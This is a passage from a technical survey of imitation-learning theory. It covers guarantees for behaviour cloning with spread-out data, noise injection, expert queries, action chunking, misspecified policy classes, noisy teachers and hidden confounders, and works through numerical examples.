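In a linear system, spread-out data are enough for a guarantee. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (Xia, Li and Mou, 2026) considers an expert whose action is a fixed matrix times the state, plus a constant, and a learner whose policy has the same form. If the expert's states vary in every direction over the episode, a learner with a small error on them must have nearly the right matrix. For example, if the states have a standard deviation of at least 0.2 in every direction and the learner's root mean squared action error is 0.01, its response to a displacement of one unit is off by at most 0.05. A matrix close enough to a stabilising one also stabilises the system. So if the learner's error on the expert's states is below a certain constant, the learner settles close to the expert's resting state, and how close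 doesn't depend on the horizon.

A nonlinear policy can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong in a small region, so Simchowitz and colleagues use a stronger condition. A distribution of states is *well-spread*, with constants L, ε and σ₀, if it has a density p and there is a bounded convex region such that

- log p changes by at most L per unit of distance inside the region, and
- a state lies outside the region, or within σ₀ of its edge, with probability at most ε.

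Suppose a car's sideways position is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, and the region extends five standard deviations to either side. Log p is steepest at the edge, where its slope is 5/20, so L is 0.25 per centimetre. With σ₀ = 2 centimetres, ε is about one in a million. Densities at two positions a centimetre apart differ by at most 28 per cent, so the data also cover the positions right beside those the car has visited. Data on a line in a plane fail the condition because they have no density in the plane.

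The theorem assumes that the state at every decision after the first is well-spread. Expert and learner must be deterministic, Lipschitz and smooth, and the expert's closed loop must be exponentially stable with constants C and ρ. The system needn't be stable on its own. Let E be the on-expert error, here the root mean squared action error summed over all decisions. If E is small enough to begin with, plain behaviour cloning satisfies

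$$\text{regret}\;\le\;c\,H\,\frac{C^2}{(1-\rho)^2}\left(E+\sqrt{\varepsilon}\right),\qquad c=16d\,(1+2L_\pi)(1+2B^2+2\beta^2),$$

where d is the number of state coordinates, L_π the policies' Lipschitz constant, B the size of the largest action and β the bound on the policies' second derivatives. Relative to E, the regret grows only linearly with the horizon instead of exponentially. E is itself a sum over H decisions, so for a fixed error per decision the bound grows with H².

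The proof uses the same tube around the expert's run as Pfrommer and colleagues. A learner stays within a distance r of that run if its policy differs from the expert's by at most (1 − ρ)r/C everywhere in the tube. Pfrommer and colleagues needed the expert's derivatives to ensure this away from the run itself. This proof instead uses other demonstrations that pass nearby. Because the density hardly changes over a distance r, the learner's average error slightly off the expert's runs can't be much larger than its average error on them, and smoothness turns this average into a bound on the worst error near a typical state. With r = √E, the probability of leaving the tube is of order E. A run that leaves the tube loses at most H points, and deviations inside it add a similar amount.

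The constants are large. With four state coordinates, ρ = 0.9, and L_π, B, β and C all equal to 1, the factor in front of H is 96,000. Because no run can lose more than H points, the theorem gives a useful guarantee only when E is below about 0.00001.

A more basic difficulty is that a stabilising expert removes the spread in positions that the theorem needs. If nothing disturbs the car and ρ = 0.9, the standard deviation of its position shrinks from 20 centimetres to about a millimetre within 50 decisions, and L rises from 0.25 to almost 50 per centimetre. This happens faster when the expert is better at returning to the same path.

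Simchowitz and colleagues acknowledge this tension, since a deterministic expert can't explore by itself. They expect the theorem to extend to an expert whose states are well-spread only when pooled over the whole episode. That would help with an expert that starts from many places, but the pooled data are still sharply peaked if the expert soon reaches its path and stays there. They also expect the theorem to hold when the states come from another well-spread source and the expert supplies only the actions.

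### Disturbing the expert's actions

Noise injection is one such source. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analyse a simple version:

1. In half of the episodes, the expert acts undisturbed.
2. In the other half, the system executes the expert's action plus a random vector of length at most σ, while the recording keeps the action the expert intended.
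3. Ordinary behaviour cloning fits one policy to all the data.

The learner is compared with the undisturbed expert, whereas Maran and colleagues compared it with a noisy one. In the two-dimensional counterexample, a single disturbance along x₁ would reveal which expert is acting.

The expert and the system must both be smooth, the expert must be Lipschitz, and the closed loop they form must be exponentially stable. The system may be unstable without the expert. For such systems, the lower bounds rule out every method that uses only ordinary demonstrations, so the data have to change.

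#### Where the noise sends the system

Random noise doesn't spread the data equally in all directions. A disturbance to one action displaces the next state, and the expert's later corrections then shrink, stretch or turn the displacement. Near the expert's run this is approximately linear, so a matrix M_{s,t} converts a small disturbance of action s into the displacement of state t. The *controllability Gramian* adds up the effects of all earlier actions:

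$$W_t=\sum_{s<t}M_{s,t}M_{s,t}^{\top}.$$

If the disturbances are independent with variance 1 in each component, W_t is the covariance matrix of the displacement. Its large eigenvalues correspond to directions in which action errors accumulate.

For example, a state might have three coordinates. With each decision, the expert reduces a displacement in the first by 10 per cent and a displacement in the second by 90 per cent. The actions have no effect on the third. After many decisions, the Gramian's eigenvalues are about 5.3, 1.0 and 0. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 then gives the first coordinate a standard deviation of 0.23 and the second 0.10, and does not move the third.

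These proportions suit the learner because its own errors also reach the state only through its actions. Those errors push the state mostly along the first coordinate, where the noisy recordings contain the most evidence about the expert's corrections. They don't move the third coordinate at all, so the learner needs no data there. In a nonlinear system some error reaches such directions, but it is on the order of the squared displacement, and Zhang and colleagues prove that smoothness limits it. Their proof therefore doesn't need data spread in every direction, as the well-spread condition requires. In effect, the noise lets the learner estimate the expert's slopes in the directions that matter without access to the expert's derivatives.

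#### The guarantee and the need for undisturbed runs

Start the learner and the expert from the same state. Let J be the expected sum, over all decisions, of the squared distances between their states and between their actions, with each decision's contribution capped at 1. Let D be the learner's expected squared action error on the mixed data, also summed over the episode. If σ is below a constant that depends on the smoothness and stability of the problem, then

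$$J\;\lesssim\;\frac{H}{\sigma^2}\,D .$$

A factor of H replaces the exponential growth. Under a mild condition that limits how often the learner makes unusually large errors, this factor also disappears once D is small, leaving a term proportional to the error on the undisturbed runs alone. The disturbed runs must determine the expert's corrections accurately enough to stabilise the learner, but additional disturbed runs beyond that point help little.

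Disturbed runs alone can be insufficient, even though they contain the expert's correct actions, because the noise moves the system off the expert's usual path and the learner has to infer what happens on the path from what happens around it. Zhang and colleagues construct two smooth experts that a single undisturbed run is enough to tell apart. For any learner that sees only n disturbed runs, the error J for at least one of the two experts is of order at least β²σ⁴ with high probability.

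The error can be this large because a smooth function, with second derivative at most β, can be zero at a distance σ from the path and still reach a value of order βσ² on it. With β = 1 and σ = 0.1, the learner's action could be off by about 0.01 on the path it is supposed to follow.

This lower bound matters mainly for systems with many action components. With m components and n demonstrations, it gives a failure probability of at least 1 − n·exp(−√m), which is uninformative for a seven-joint arm with 14 or more demonstrations. With fewer components, the noise will sometimes leave the system close to its usual path by chance.

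The upper bounds differ more clearly. For disturbed runs alone, Zhang and colleagues obtain a bound that behaves like D/σ² + σ², so the noise must shrink as the learner improves. If D = 0.0001, the sum is smallest at σ = 0.1, where it equals 0.02. Adding undisturbed runs removes the second term, and σ can stay as large as smoothness permits. At σ = 0.5, the remaining term is 0.0004. These figures omit constants and the factor H. The bound for disturbed runs alone also requires noise to reach every direction of the state, which is impossible in many systems.

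Recording the noisy action instead of the intended one would be a worse mistake, because the learner would have to fit the noise as well and its regression error would grow with σ.

### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

DAgger queries the expert in the states the learner reaches, so it doesn't need noise to find them. Its benefit depends on recoverability when the action set is finite, and on the stability of the expert's closed loop when actions are continuous.

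As in the proof of Pfrommer and colleagues, the learner's run is a disturbed run of the expert's closed loop. Let e_h be the size of the disturbance at decision h, in the state the learner has reached. Stability limits the sum of the resulting displacements to C/(1 − ρ) times the sum of the disturbances. If the expert has Lipschitz constant L_π, and costs change by at most one unit per unit of state or action, then

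$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\left(1+\frac{C(1+L_\pi)}{1-\rho}\right)\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}\,[e_h].$$

With C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and L_π = 1, the factor is 21 for any horizon. This argument requires neither smoothness nor spread-out data, because the error is measured on the states the learner visits. It doesn't give a way to make that error small, which in general takes repeated rounds of queries to the expert. Zhang and colleagues conclude from their own theorem that this interaction is not necessary in principle, but they leave open how much it helps beyond noise injection.

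#### A plasma that cloning fails to stabilise

Xia and colleagues prove a similar contrast for a model of plasma, the hot ionised gas in fusion reactors. The model tracks the density of particles over position and velocity. Ripples in the density create an electric field, which can amplify the ripples exponentially. The expert applies an external field that exactly cancels the plasma's own. The particles then drift freely at different speeds, which smooths out the ripples, and the plasma's field dies out exponentially.

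In the example where cloning fails, two wavelengths are unstable, but every expert run starts with a ripple of only the longer one. The learner cancels the field of the longer wave, ignores the shorter wave and adds a constant field of strength ε with the shorter wavelength. On the expert's runs, its error is always ε. When the learner controls the plasma, the shorter wave grows in proportion to εe^{0.257t}, doubling about every 2.7 units of time. If ε is one millionth, the wave reaches order 1 after about 54 units.

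Xia and colleagues attribute this to the way a plasma mixes, and contrast it with finite-dimensional linear systems. Missing data seem to explain it equally well. Their guarantee for linear systems assumes that the expert's states vary in every direction. In the example from Tu and colleagues, one coordinate doubles at each step and is absent from the data, and imitation fails in the same way without any mixing.

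With queries, the learner's error is the difference between its field and the one the expert would apply to the *learner's* plasma. Let ε now be the square root of the expected squared error, accumulated over the run, divided by √η, where η is the accepted probability of failure. If the initial density is smooth enough and the learner's field is Lipschitz in space, then with probability at least 1 − η the plasma's field has strength at most

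$$C_1e^{-C_2t}+C_1\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,(1+t)^9$$

for all times t up to order ε^(−2/9). The error now grows as a power of time instead of exponentially.

The ninth power makes this guarantee weak in practice. Ignoring constants, the bound exceeds 1 after little more than one unit of time when ε is one millionth. The guaranteed time is longer than the cloning example's 1/0.257 × ln(1/ε) only when ε is below about 10⁻⁴⁷. However, the bound covers every learner with a given error, and most may do far better. In Xia and colleagues' simulations, one round of queries delayed the instability considerably.

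This expert is also unusually easy to query, because in a simulator a formula gives its answer for any state of the plasma, including states that would never arise under its own control.

### Executing several actions before looking again

Action chunking leaves the demonstrations unchanged. The learner predicts the next ℓ actions from the current state and executes them without feedback before observing the state again. This can prevent a learned policy from destabilising a stable system.

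In the earlier pair of one-dimensional systems, the next state is 0.5x + a or 0.5x − a. The first expert chooses a = −x, and a learner that applies this rule in the second system multiplies x by 1.5 at every step. If the learner instead computes a chunk of four actions by simulating the first system from x = 1, it gets −1, 0.5, −0.25 and 0.125. Executing these in the second system takes the state from 1 to 1.5, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.0625. With chunks of only two actions, the displacement falls to a quarter after each chunk and to about a millionth after 20 steps.

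The learner here has both the wrong policy and the wrong model of the system. It succeeds because the simulated and real systems are both stable. The simulated states settle, so the later actions in the chunk become small, and the real system has time to recover from the earlier ones.

The same reasoning gives a rough condition for the chunk length. Let two runs of the chunked policy start a distance d apart, and let the real and simulated systems both be stable with constants C and ρ. The two sequences of planned actions differ by at most L_πCρ^{k−1}d at step k. After ℓ steps, the distance between the real states is at most

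$$\left(C\rho^{\ell}+\ell\,C^2L_\pi\,\rho^{\,\ell-1}\right)d .$$

When the factor multiplying d is below 1, every chunk brings the runs closer together. With C = L_π = 1 and ρ = 0.5, this requires chunks of at least three actions. The minimum rises to eight if the policy reacts ten times as strongly (L_π = 10), or to 35 if instead ρ = 0.9.

Zhang and colleagues prove that it suffices for ℓ to exceed a threshold of the form

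$$\frac{\log\big(\mathrm{poly}(L_\pi,C)\big)}{\log(1/\rho)},$$

where poly stands for some polynomial. J is then at most a constant times the squared on-expert error of the chunks, and the constant doesn't depend on the horizon. Beyond the threshold, longer chunks add little and leave the system without feedback for longer.

The learner must execute the chunks it predicts. If the learner in the example predicts four actions but executes only the first before predicting again, it always takes the action −x, and the displacement grows by 50% at every step. A policy executed this way is an ordinary function of the current state, so the exponential lower bounds apply to it if it is smooth.

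The theorem doesn't require the simulation to be accurate, and a network that predicts whole chunks may contain no explicit simulation. The chunks must still be ones that *some* stable combination of policy and model would produce. The expert's own chunks meet this condition, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee that the learner's do. Zhang and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest enforcing the condition during training.

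The system must be open-loop stable, or errors made early in a chunk will grow until the next observation. Robot arms that track target positions may qualify, but *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* reports that clearly stable states are rare in twelve simulated manipulation tasks.

Without this contraction, the guarantee is much weaker. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that the system and the policies have Lipschitz constant 1. The error of a policy that chooses one action at a time can then grow by a factor of order 2^H, while chunks of k actions limit the factor to order (k + 1)^(H/k). For H = 100, these factors are about 10³⁰ without chunks, 26 billion with chunks of ten and 2,601 with chunks of 50. Only chunks that cover a fixed fraction of the episode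 avoid exponential growth.

A policy that chooses a new action at every step, but bases it on the observation from k steps earlier, has the same bound. The benefit in this setting therefore comes from using older observations, which the learner's errors have had less time to distort. Lazzati and colleagues also consider arms that move roughly to the commanded position at each step. For these arms, the error grows only by a factor of order H² with single actions, and H²/k with chunks or delayed observations.

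### What the expert must still provide

The table puts the guarantees on a common scale, where δ is the root mean squared action error per decision. The error bounds for noise injection and chunking are on squared distances, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality converts them into bounds on regret. All entries omit constants.

| Method | Required of the expert | Required of the system and learner | Regret |
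|---|---|---|---|
| Spread-out data | Smooth and stabilising, yet visits varied states in every direction | Smooth learner | H²δ + H√ε |
| Noise injection | Smooth and stabilising; keeps correcting properly while noise disturbs its actions | Smooth system and learner | H^(3/2)δ |
| Queries | Lipschitz and stabilising; can answer in any state the learner reaches | Error δ in the learner's own states | Hδ |
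| Action chunking | Lipschitz and stabilising | Open-loop stable system; chunks that fit a stable model | Hδ |

A human demonstrator may find the second requirement easier to meet than the third, because most skills involve correcting small pushes, while a query may concern a situation the person would never have allowed to develop. However, Zhang and colleagues caution that adding equal noise to all action components may be undesirable for highly dexterous robots. Programmed experts can also lack smoothness, for example controllers that solve a new optimisation problem at every step.

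All four guarantees assume a deterministic expert, so none covers a demonstrator who passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right.

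## Theorems for noisy experts and for experts the learner cannot represent

Many of the guarantees so far assume realizability, which means that the learner's policy class contains the expert. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, give several reasons this often fails. A human driver may understand hand gestures that a car's perception system can't recognise, and a humanoid robot can't reproduce every human movement. Even two robots of the same model differ, because wear and manufacturing flaws change the lengths of their links. More recordings don't solve this problem. The learner has to make some mistakes, and at most it can choose ones that do little harm to its performance.

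### How a small gap grows with the horizon

Let ε_mis² be the smallest squared Hellinger distance between the expert's trajectory distribution and that of any policy in the class. Under realizability it is zero. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, look for learners whose squared distance D² from the expert satisfies

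$$D^2\;\le\;C\,\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}^2+\text{a term that vanishes as } n \text{ grows}.$$

With unlimited data, the regret is then at most of order R√C·ε_mis, where R is the largest possible return. If C is a small constant, the learner does about as well as the class allows.

For behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, C can grow in proportion to the horizon. Suppose a drive has 100 decisions and it rains in 2 per cent of drives. The class contains two policies:

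- Policy A matches the expert exactly in dry weather, but in rain it gives each of the expert's actions a probability of only 0.1.
- Policy B gives the expert's first action a probability of 0.1 in every drive, and matches the expert from then on.

Each action with probability 0.1 adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the loss. Policy A's loss is 230 in a rainy drive, which averages 4.6 over all drives. Policy B's loss is 2.3 in every drive. Cloning therefore selects B, however many recordings it has, even though A reproduces the expert's behaviour in 98 per cent of drives and B in only 10 per cent.

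Let W be the largest factor by which the expert's probability for an action exceeds a candidate's, which is 10 in this example. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that cloning achieves a C of order H log W/δ, where δ is the accepted probability of failure. The factor H log W remains even with unlimited data. For H = 100 and W = 10 it is 230, so if a gap makes the best policy lose 1 per cent of the return, the cloned policy could lose about 15 per cent. If a candidate gives zero probability to one of the expert's actions, W is infinite and a single recording can rule out an otherwise excellent policy.

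The other two factors are easier to remove. The 1/δ comes from the chance that one unlucky recording of a rare event changes which policy the learner chooses. A learner can avoid this by training on several separate parts of the data and comparing the resulting policies with a more robust criterion. W matters much less if the learner knows the probabilities the expert gave to its own actions, because the learner can then mix a little of them into each candidate policy. This is possible when the expert is a neural network, but a recording of a human driver doesn't contain such probabilities.

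### Enough information, too much computation

The more robust criterion is the *ρ-estimator*, which comes from statistics. It compares two policies by the ratio x of the probabilities they give to a whole recorded trajectory. Where the logarithmic loss would use −log x, the ρ-estimator uses

$$\tau(x)=\frac{\sqrt{1/x}-1}{\sqrt{1/x}+1},$$

which always lies between −1 and 1. In the example, a rainy drive now counts at most 1 point against policy A, and each dry drive counts about 0.52 in its favour. Policy A wins easily. In general, the learner chooses the policy whose strongest rival beats it by the least.

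Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this makes C a constant that does not depend on the horizon and, up to constant factors, needs no more recordings than cloning does under realizability. Recordings therefore contain enough information to avoid the factor H. The obstacle is computation, since the learner must search over pairs of policies and its objective no longer splits into a sum over decisions.

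If each decision has its own rule, methods that add up a separate loss for each decision can't in general achieve a C smaller than order H. This includes forward training, even though it consults the expert. However, the result is only weak evidence of practical harm, because ε_mis² is 2^(−H) in the environment used to prove it. For H = 100, the learner's unavoidable error there is only about 10^(−28).

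Rohatgi and colleagues also examine whether a different kind of algorithm might be both fast and robust. They consider policies that choose each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of known features. Language models choose each word or word fragment in a similar way, but they also learn the features. If the class contains the expert, an efficient algorithm can find good weights. If the class does not contain the expert, no efficient algorithm can keep C constant as the horizon grows, under a standard cryptographic assumption. With only two actions, a polynomial-time algorithm can reduce C to at most H/K, rounded up, for any fixed K. For example, K = 10 gives C = 10 at a horizon of 100. A larger K requires more computation.

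### Finding out which mistakes are expensive

Hellinger distance does not distinguish departures from the expert that ruin the drive from those that make no difference. A learner can distinguish them if it can practise in the environment or knows the environment's dynamics.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues first consider a learner that knows the dynamics. It can compute how often each candidate policy visits each state and takes each action there, and compare these frequencies with the recordings. The learner's error from misspecification grows only linearly with the horizon. But the method compares every pair of policies. A class of 22,000 policies requires about 240 million comparisons, and the method is impossible for neural networks.

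Jia and colleagues proved a lower bound showing that practice alone isn't enough. For any number C of policies up to 2^H, where H is the number of decisions, there are problems in which finding a nearly optimal policy takes on the order of C queries to the expert or C trials in a simulator. With 30 decisions, C can be a billion. The expert here is more helpful than the one DAgger consults, since it reveals the exact expected return of any action.

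An efficient algorithm therefore needs a further assumption. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues propose one about the flexibility of the policy class. For a given learner policy and reward, they compare two gains in the states the expert visits: the gain from switching to the best action in each state, and the gain from the best switch available within the class. The *completeness error* ε_Π is the largest difference between the two, over all policies the learner might have and all rewards it might be asked to earn. This error can be small even when the class lacks the expert. For example, a robot may be unable to copy a person's fine finger movements but have a coarser grip that works nearly as well.

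Their algorithm alternates between two steps. It picks the reward function that most favours the expert over the learner, then improves the learner's policy for that reward, starting from states in the expert's recordings. With unlimited expert data,

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;H\varepsilon_\Pi+H^2\varepsilon+H\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal R|}{n}},$$

where ε is the error of each policy improvement, 𝓡 is the set of possible reward functions and n is now the number of rounds. More computation reduces the last two terms but not the first. That term is linear in the horizon only if ε_Π stays bounded as episodes get longer. Since ε_Π can be as large as H, the worst case is again quadratic, as it was for the recoverability constant μ.

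Starting the learner from the expert's states can also waste effort. A humanoid robot that starts halfway through a backflip may learn to land it even if it can't jump high enough to reach that point. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that adding starting states from other data can help, if those data cover the states visited by the best policy the learner can carry out. A clumsy demonstrator with the same body as the learner may therefore provide useful starting states that a skilled one with a different body can't.

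### Assuming structure in the environment instead

Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, drop the assumption about the expert altogether. They doubt that people fit any simple policy class, because human behaviour changes over time, can be irrational and may respond to things the recording leaves out. Their assumption concerns the environment. They require d known features φ₁, …, φ_d such that for *every* policy π there are weights θ with

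$$Q^\pi(x,a)=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\theta_j\,\varphi_j(x,a).$$

This is *linear Q-realizability*. Here Q^π(x, a) is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state x and then following π.

The Q in the performance difference lemma is the expected return from taking an action and then following the learner's policy. This Q is unknown, but it equals some weighted sum of the features. For any expert, if the expert's actions are hardly better than the learner's under every weighted sum of the features, they are also hardly better under the true Q.

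The algorithm, called SPOIL, searches for a policy with this property:

1. Find the weights that make the recorded actions look most superior to the current policy's actions.
2. Make the policy more likely to choose actions that have a high value under these weights.
3. Repeat both steps many times, and return one of the resulting policies at random.

The expert may act at random and may have a memory. This is consistent with the earlier example of the 100 million coin tosses, where no short list of features could express Q because the reward depended on every toss. If the tosses didn't affect the return, Q would be the same for left and right, and the learner could ignore the tosses.

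The guarantee from Moulin and colleagues requires on the order of d/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) expert samples for a regret of ε. With ten features and γ = 0.99, a regret of 1 out of a possible 100 requires about a billion samples, ignoring constants. If Q belongs to a known class of nonlinear functions, the number grows with 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε². The assumption is also strong, since it must hold for bad policies as well as good ones and restricts both the rewards and the dynamics. It is still attractive because an engineer may understand a machine's physics much better than its operator's habits.

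### Asking for help when possible experts disagree

A learner that is unsure what the expert would do can also ask. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) develops this idea for environments that never restart, so a mistake may have permanent effects. The imitator has a list of possible demonstrators and gives each a positive prior weight. The true demonstrator must still be on the list (realizability), but the list may be countably infinite and may include every program that runs in linear time. The policies may be random and depend on the whole history, and the environment may be arbitrary.

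At each step, the imitator does the following:

1. It updates the weights by Bayes's rule, using only actions that the demonstrator chose.
2. It selects the leading policies. A policy is among them if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all policies ranked above it.
3. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading policy gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

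Suppose one leading policy goes left with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.6. The imitator then goes left with probability 0.6, goes right with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.1. If one policy always goes left and the other always goes right, the imitator always asks.

Let w be the true demonstrator's prior weight. With probability at least 1 − α/w, the true policy remains among the leading ones forever. As long as it does, the probability that the imitator picks a given action by itself is never higher than the demonstrator's probability of picking it. If the imitator asks the demonstrator with probability θ, the demonstrator's choices add at most θ times the demonstrator's probability of that action. The action's total probability is therefore at most 1 + θ times what it would be with the demonstrator in charge. Anything the demonstrator would never do remains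 impossible, and a rare event can become more likely only through these factors of 1 + θ.

Asking also becomes rare. The expected sum of θ³ over an unlimited run is at most

$$s=\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right),$$

where |𝒜| is the number of actions.

Cohen and colleagues then show that if an event within the first t steps has a very small probability p under the demonstrator, the chance that it occurs under the imitator while the true policy is among the leading ones is at most roughly t²s/(ln(1/p))³. This bound tends to zero with p, but extremely slowly. With two actions, a prior weight of 0.5, α = 0.05 and 1,000 steps, it falls below 1 only if p is less than about 10^(−4,300), so it gives no useful limit for an accident that the demonstrator would cause once in a million runs.

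The method can do far better than its bounds. In a toy example by Cohen and colleagues, the imitator started with about half a million possible demonstrators and asked for help around 490 times in 32,768 steps. If all candidates start with equal weight, s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ in this example. Choosing α is difficult in practice because it should be well below w, which is unknown. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that realizability is infeasible in many settings, even with such a large class.

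A learner with no one to ask may be able to stop instead. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) considers a policy trained in one environment and used in another with different dynamics. The learner has ordinary recordings of the expert from the first environment but sees only the expert's states in the second. It compares its policy with a few others that also fit the recordings, and stops when any of them first disagrees. The guarantees weaken gradually as the policy class becomes less able to represent the expert. They cover only what happens before the learner stops, so they suit a car that can pull over better than an aircraft in flight.

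### A teacher who errs at random

A learner may be able to represent the expert but have only flawed recordings of it. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, model a teacher who usually follows a good policy π\* and otherwise follows a corrupting policy ν:

$$\pi^\star_\eta=(1-\eta)\,\pi^\star+\eta\,\nu .$$

Unlike in noise injection, the recording contains the action the teacher executed, good or bad.

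The problem is hard because the learner's benchmark is the clean policy π\*. Suppose a task succeeds only if all 100 actions are right, and the teacher gets each one wrong with probability 0.05. The teacher then succeeds in 0.6 per cent of episodes. If this random teacher were the benchmark, the log-loss guarantee for random experts would apply, with no exponential dependence on the horizon, but a perfect copy of the teacher would also fail in 99.4 per cent of episodes. To match the clean policy, the learner has to succeed every time, even though only about one in 169 recordings shows a success.

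Sriraman and colleagues first assume that the learner knows both η and ν. It can then choose the policy whose noisy version best fits the recordings. Let D² be the squared distance between the clean policies of learner and teacher, and D²_η the distance between their noisy versions. The theorem states that

$$D^2\;\le\;\frac{2\,(1+\eta(2\kappa-1))}{(1-\eta)^{H+2}}\;D^2_\eta ,$$

where κ depends on the kind of noise and is 1 if the clean policies are deterministic. Since D²_η shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the number of recordings must grow like (1 − η)^(−(H+2)). For η = 0.05 and H = 100, this factor is about 187. For H = 500 it is about 150 billion. With an error rate of 1 per cent and 100 decisions it is less than 3, so noise becomes a serious problem only when η is well above 1/H.

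The factor is unavoidable in the worst case. The proof uses an environment where the right action leads to the next decision and any wrong action leads to a dead end. Two possible clean policies differ only at the last decision. Either policy would always reach that decision, but the noisy teacher reaches it with probability 0.95⁹⁹, or about once in 160 episodes. Recordings that end before it look the same under both policies. Sriraman and colleagues use a similar construction to prove an exponential lower bound for every method that uses only recordings.

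This argument depends on the dead end. If actions had no effect on later states, every recording would show the teacher's choice at all H decisions, and known noise would increase the required data only by a constant factor when the clean policies are deterministic. Most real tasks probably lie between these extremes, since people can recover from many slips.

### Consulting the noisy teacher in the student's own states

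A student that controls the system itself can reach the last decision without the teacher's mistakes and ask for advice there. The advice may be wrong, but the student doesn't execute it, so one bad answer doesn't spoil the rest of the episode. If the distance between the noisy policies refers to the teacher's answers in the student's states, the factor in the theorem falls to a constant times

$$\frac{1+\eta\kappa}{(1-\eta)^2},$$

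which does not depend on the horizon. For η = 0.05 and κ = 1, it is about 1.2.

The student still has to make that distance small. The algorithm NAIL does this by keeping a weight for every policy in the class. In each round, it runs the weighted mixture of policies, asks the teacher for an action in every state it visits, and increases the weights of policies whose noisy versions predicted the answers well. To bring D² down to ε, it needs at most on the order of

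$$n\;\approx\;\frac{H^2\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon^2(1-\eta)^2}$$

rounds, for any known noise.

#### Noise that hides rare actions

The constant κ comes from the *domination condition*. For every action that the clean teacher or the student might take, the corrupting policy's probability of taking it must be at most κ times the sum of the two clean policies' probabilities. The condition excludes noise that hides rare actions. Suppose one candidate never brakes on an open road and another brakes in 1 per cent of decisions. Without noise, a single recorded braking identifies the second candidate. If η is 0.05 and the corrupting policy brakes half the time, the two candidates brake in 2.5 and 3.45 per cent of decisions. Distinguishing them then takes about 13 times as much data as it would without noise, and κ must be at least 50.

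Sriraman and colleagues prove that without a fixed κ, some dependence on the horizon remains even with queries. With a fixed κ, another algorithm removes this dependence by testing the candidate policies, but the number of rounds then grows with the number of policies instead of its logarithm. For a class of 22,000 policies, this factor rises from 10 to 22,000.

#### A deterministic clean expert

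A deterministic clean policy always satisfies the condition with κ = 1, and the learner can imitate it without knowing the noise. Suppose the corrupting policy gives no action a probability above ρ. The teacher then chooses the right action with probability at least 1 − η and any particular wrong action with probability at most ηρ, so the right action is the most frequent whenever η(1 + ρ) is below 1. For ρ = 0.5, the teacher can follow the corrupting policy in almost two thirds of decisions.

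A variant of NAIL uses this fact. It always executes the action that currently has the most support, and it requires only upper bounds on η and ρ. If α is the upper bound on η, the number of rounds is of order log|Π|/(ε(1 − α(1 + ρ))²), which does not depend on the horizon.

The table shows how many episodes the bounds require for D² = 0.1, with η = 0.05 and log|Π| = 10. It omits constants, and the last row uses α = 0.05 and ρ = 0.5.

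| Source of data | Clean expert | Noise | H = 100 | H = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | Deterministic | Known | 20,000 | 1.6 × 10¹³ |
| Recordings | Random | Known | 3.5 million | 2.9 × 10¹⁵ |
| Queries | Random | Known | 11 million | 280 million |
| Queries | Deterministic | Unknown | 120 | 120 |

For a random clean expert, the bound for queries is smaller only once episodes reach about 134 decisions, because a polynomial bound can exceed an exponential one when episodes are short. For a deterministic expert, queries have a large advantage at both horizons.

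If the clean expert may be random and the noise is unknown, even unlimited data can be not enough to identify the clean expert. A driver who brakes late in 5 per cent of cases could be a perfect driver with 5 per cent noise, or one who normally brakes late that often. Both would produce the same recordings and the same answers to queries. The learner should leave out the late braking in the first case and copy it in the second.

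## Theorems for hidden information and for logged data from a behaviour policy

A driver who seems to brake at random may be reacting to something missing from the recording, such as the brake light of the car ahead. Most of the theorems so far rule this out by assuming that the expert's action distribution depends only on what the learner also sees. An example with a single decision shows why the hidden cause can't be treated as ordinary randomness in the expert.

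### A brake light the learner cannot see

Suppose the car ahead brakes 20 per cent of the time. The driver behind it sees the brake light and brakes exactly when the light is on. Each correct reaction earns one point, so this driver always earns 1. The learner has only drone footage, which shows that the driver brakes 20 per cent of the time but doesn't show the brake light. A learner that brakes at random with this frequency reacts correctly with probability 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68.

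This learner reproduces the recorded action frequencies exactly but still loses almost a third of the expert's return, and more footage would not help. Never braking would earn 0.8, but the learner has no basis for preferring it because it doesn't observe rewards. If a missed light meant a crash, always braking would be better.

The drone scenario comes from *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022). In the paper's version, the footage also shows the cars' positions and speeds, but these don't reveal how the driver should react. The cloned policy earns 0.5 on average, and the driver earns 1.

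Foster and colleagues' guarantee for stochastic experts doesn't apply here because its proof requires the environment to respond to an action the same way no matter who chose it. The driver's braking coincides with danger ahead, but the learner's does not.

### Which hidden causes matter

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* proves that cloning with unlimited recordings exactly matches the expert's expected return under two conditions. First, there must be no unobserved confounding, which means roughly that nothing unrecorded influences both the expert's actions and their outcomes. Second, the learner's inputs must include every recorded variable that the expert's action directly depends on.

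Under these conditions, one can compute the return of any policy π by reweighting the expert's episodes:

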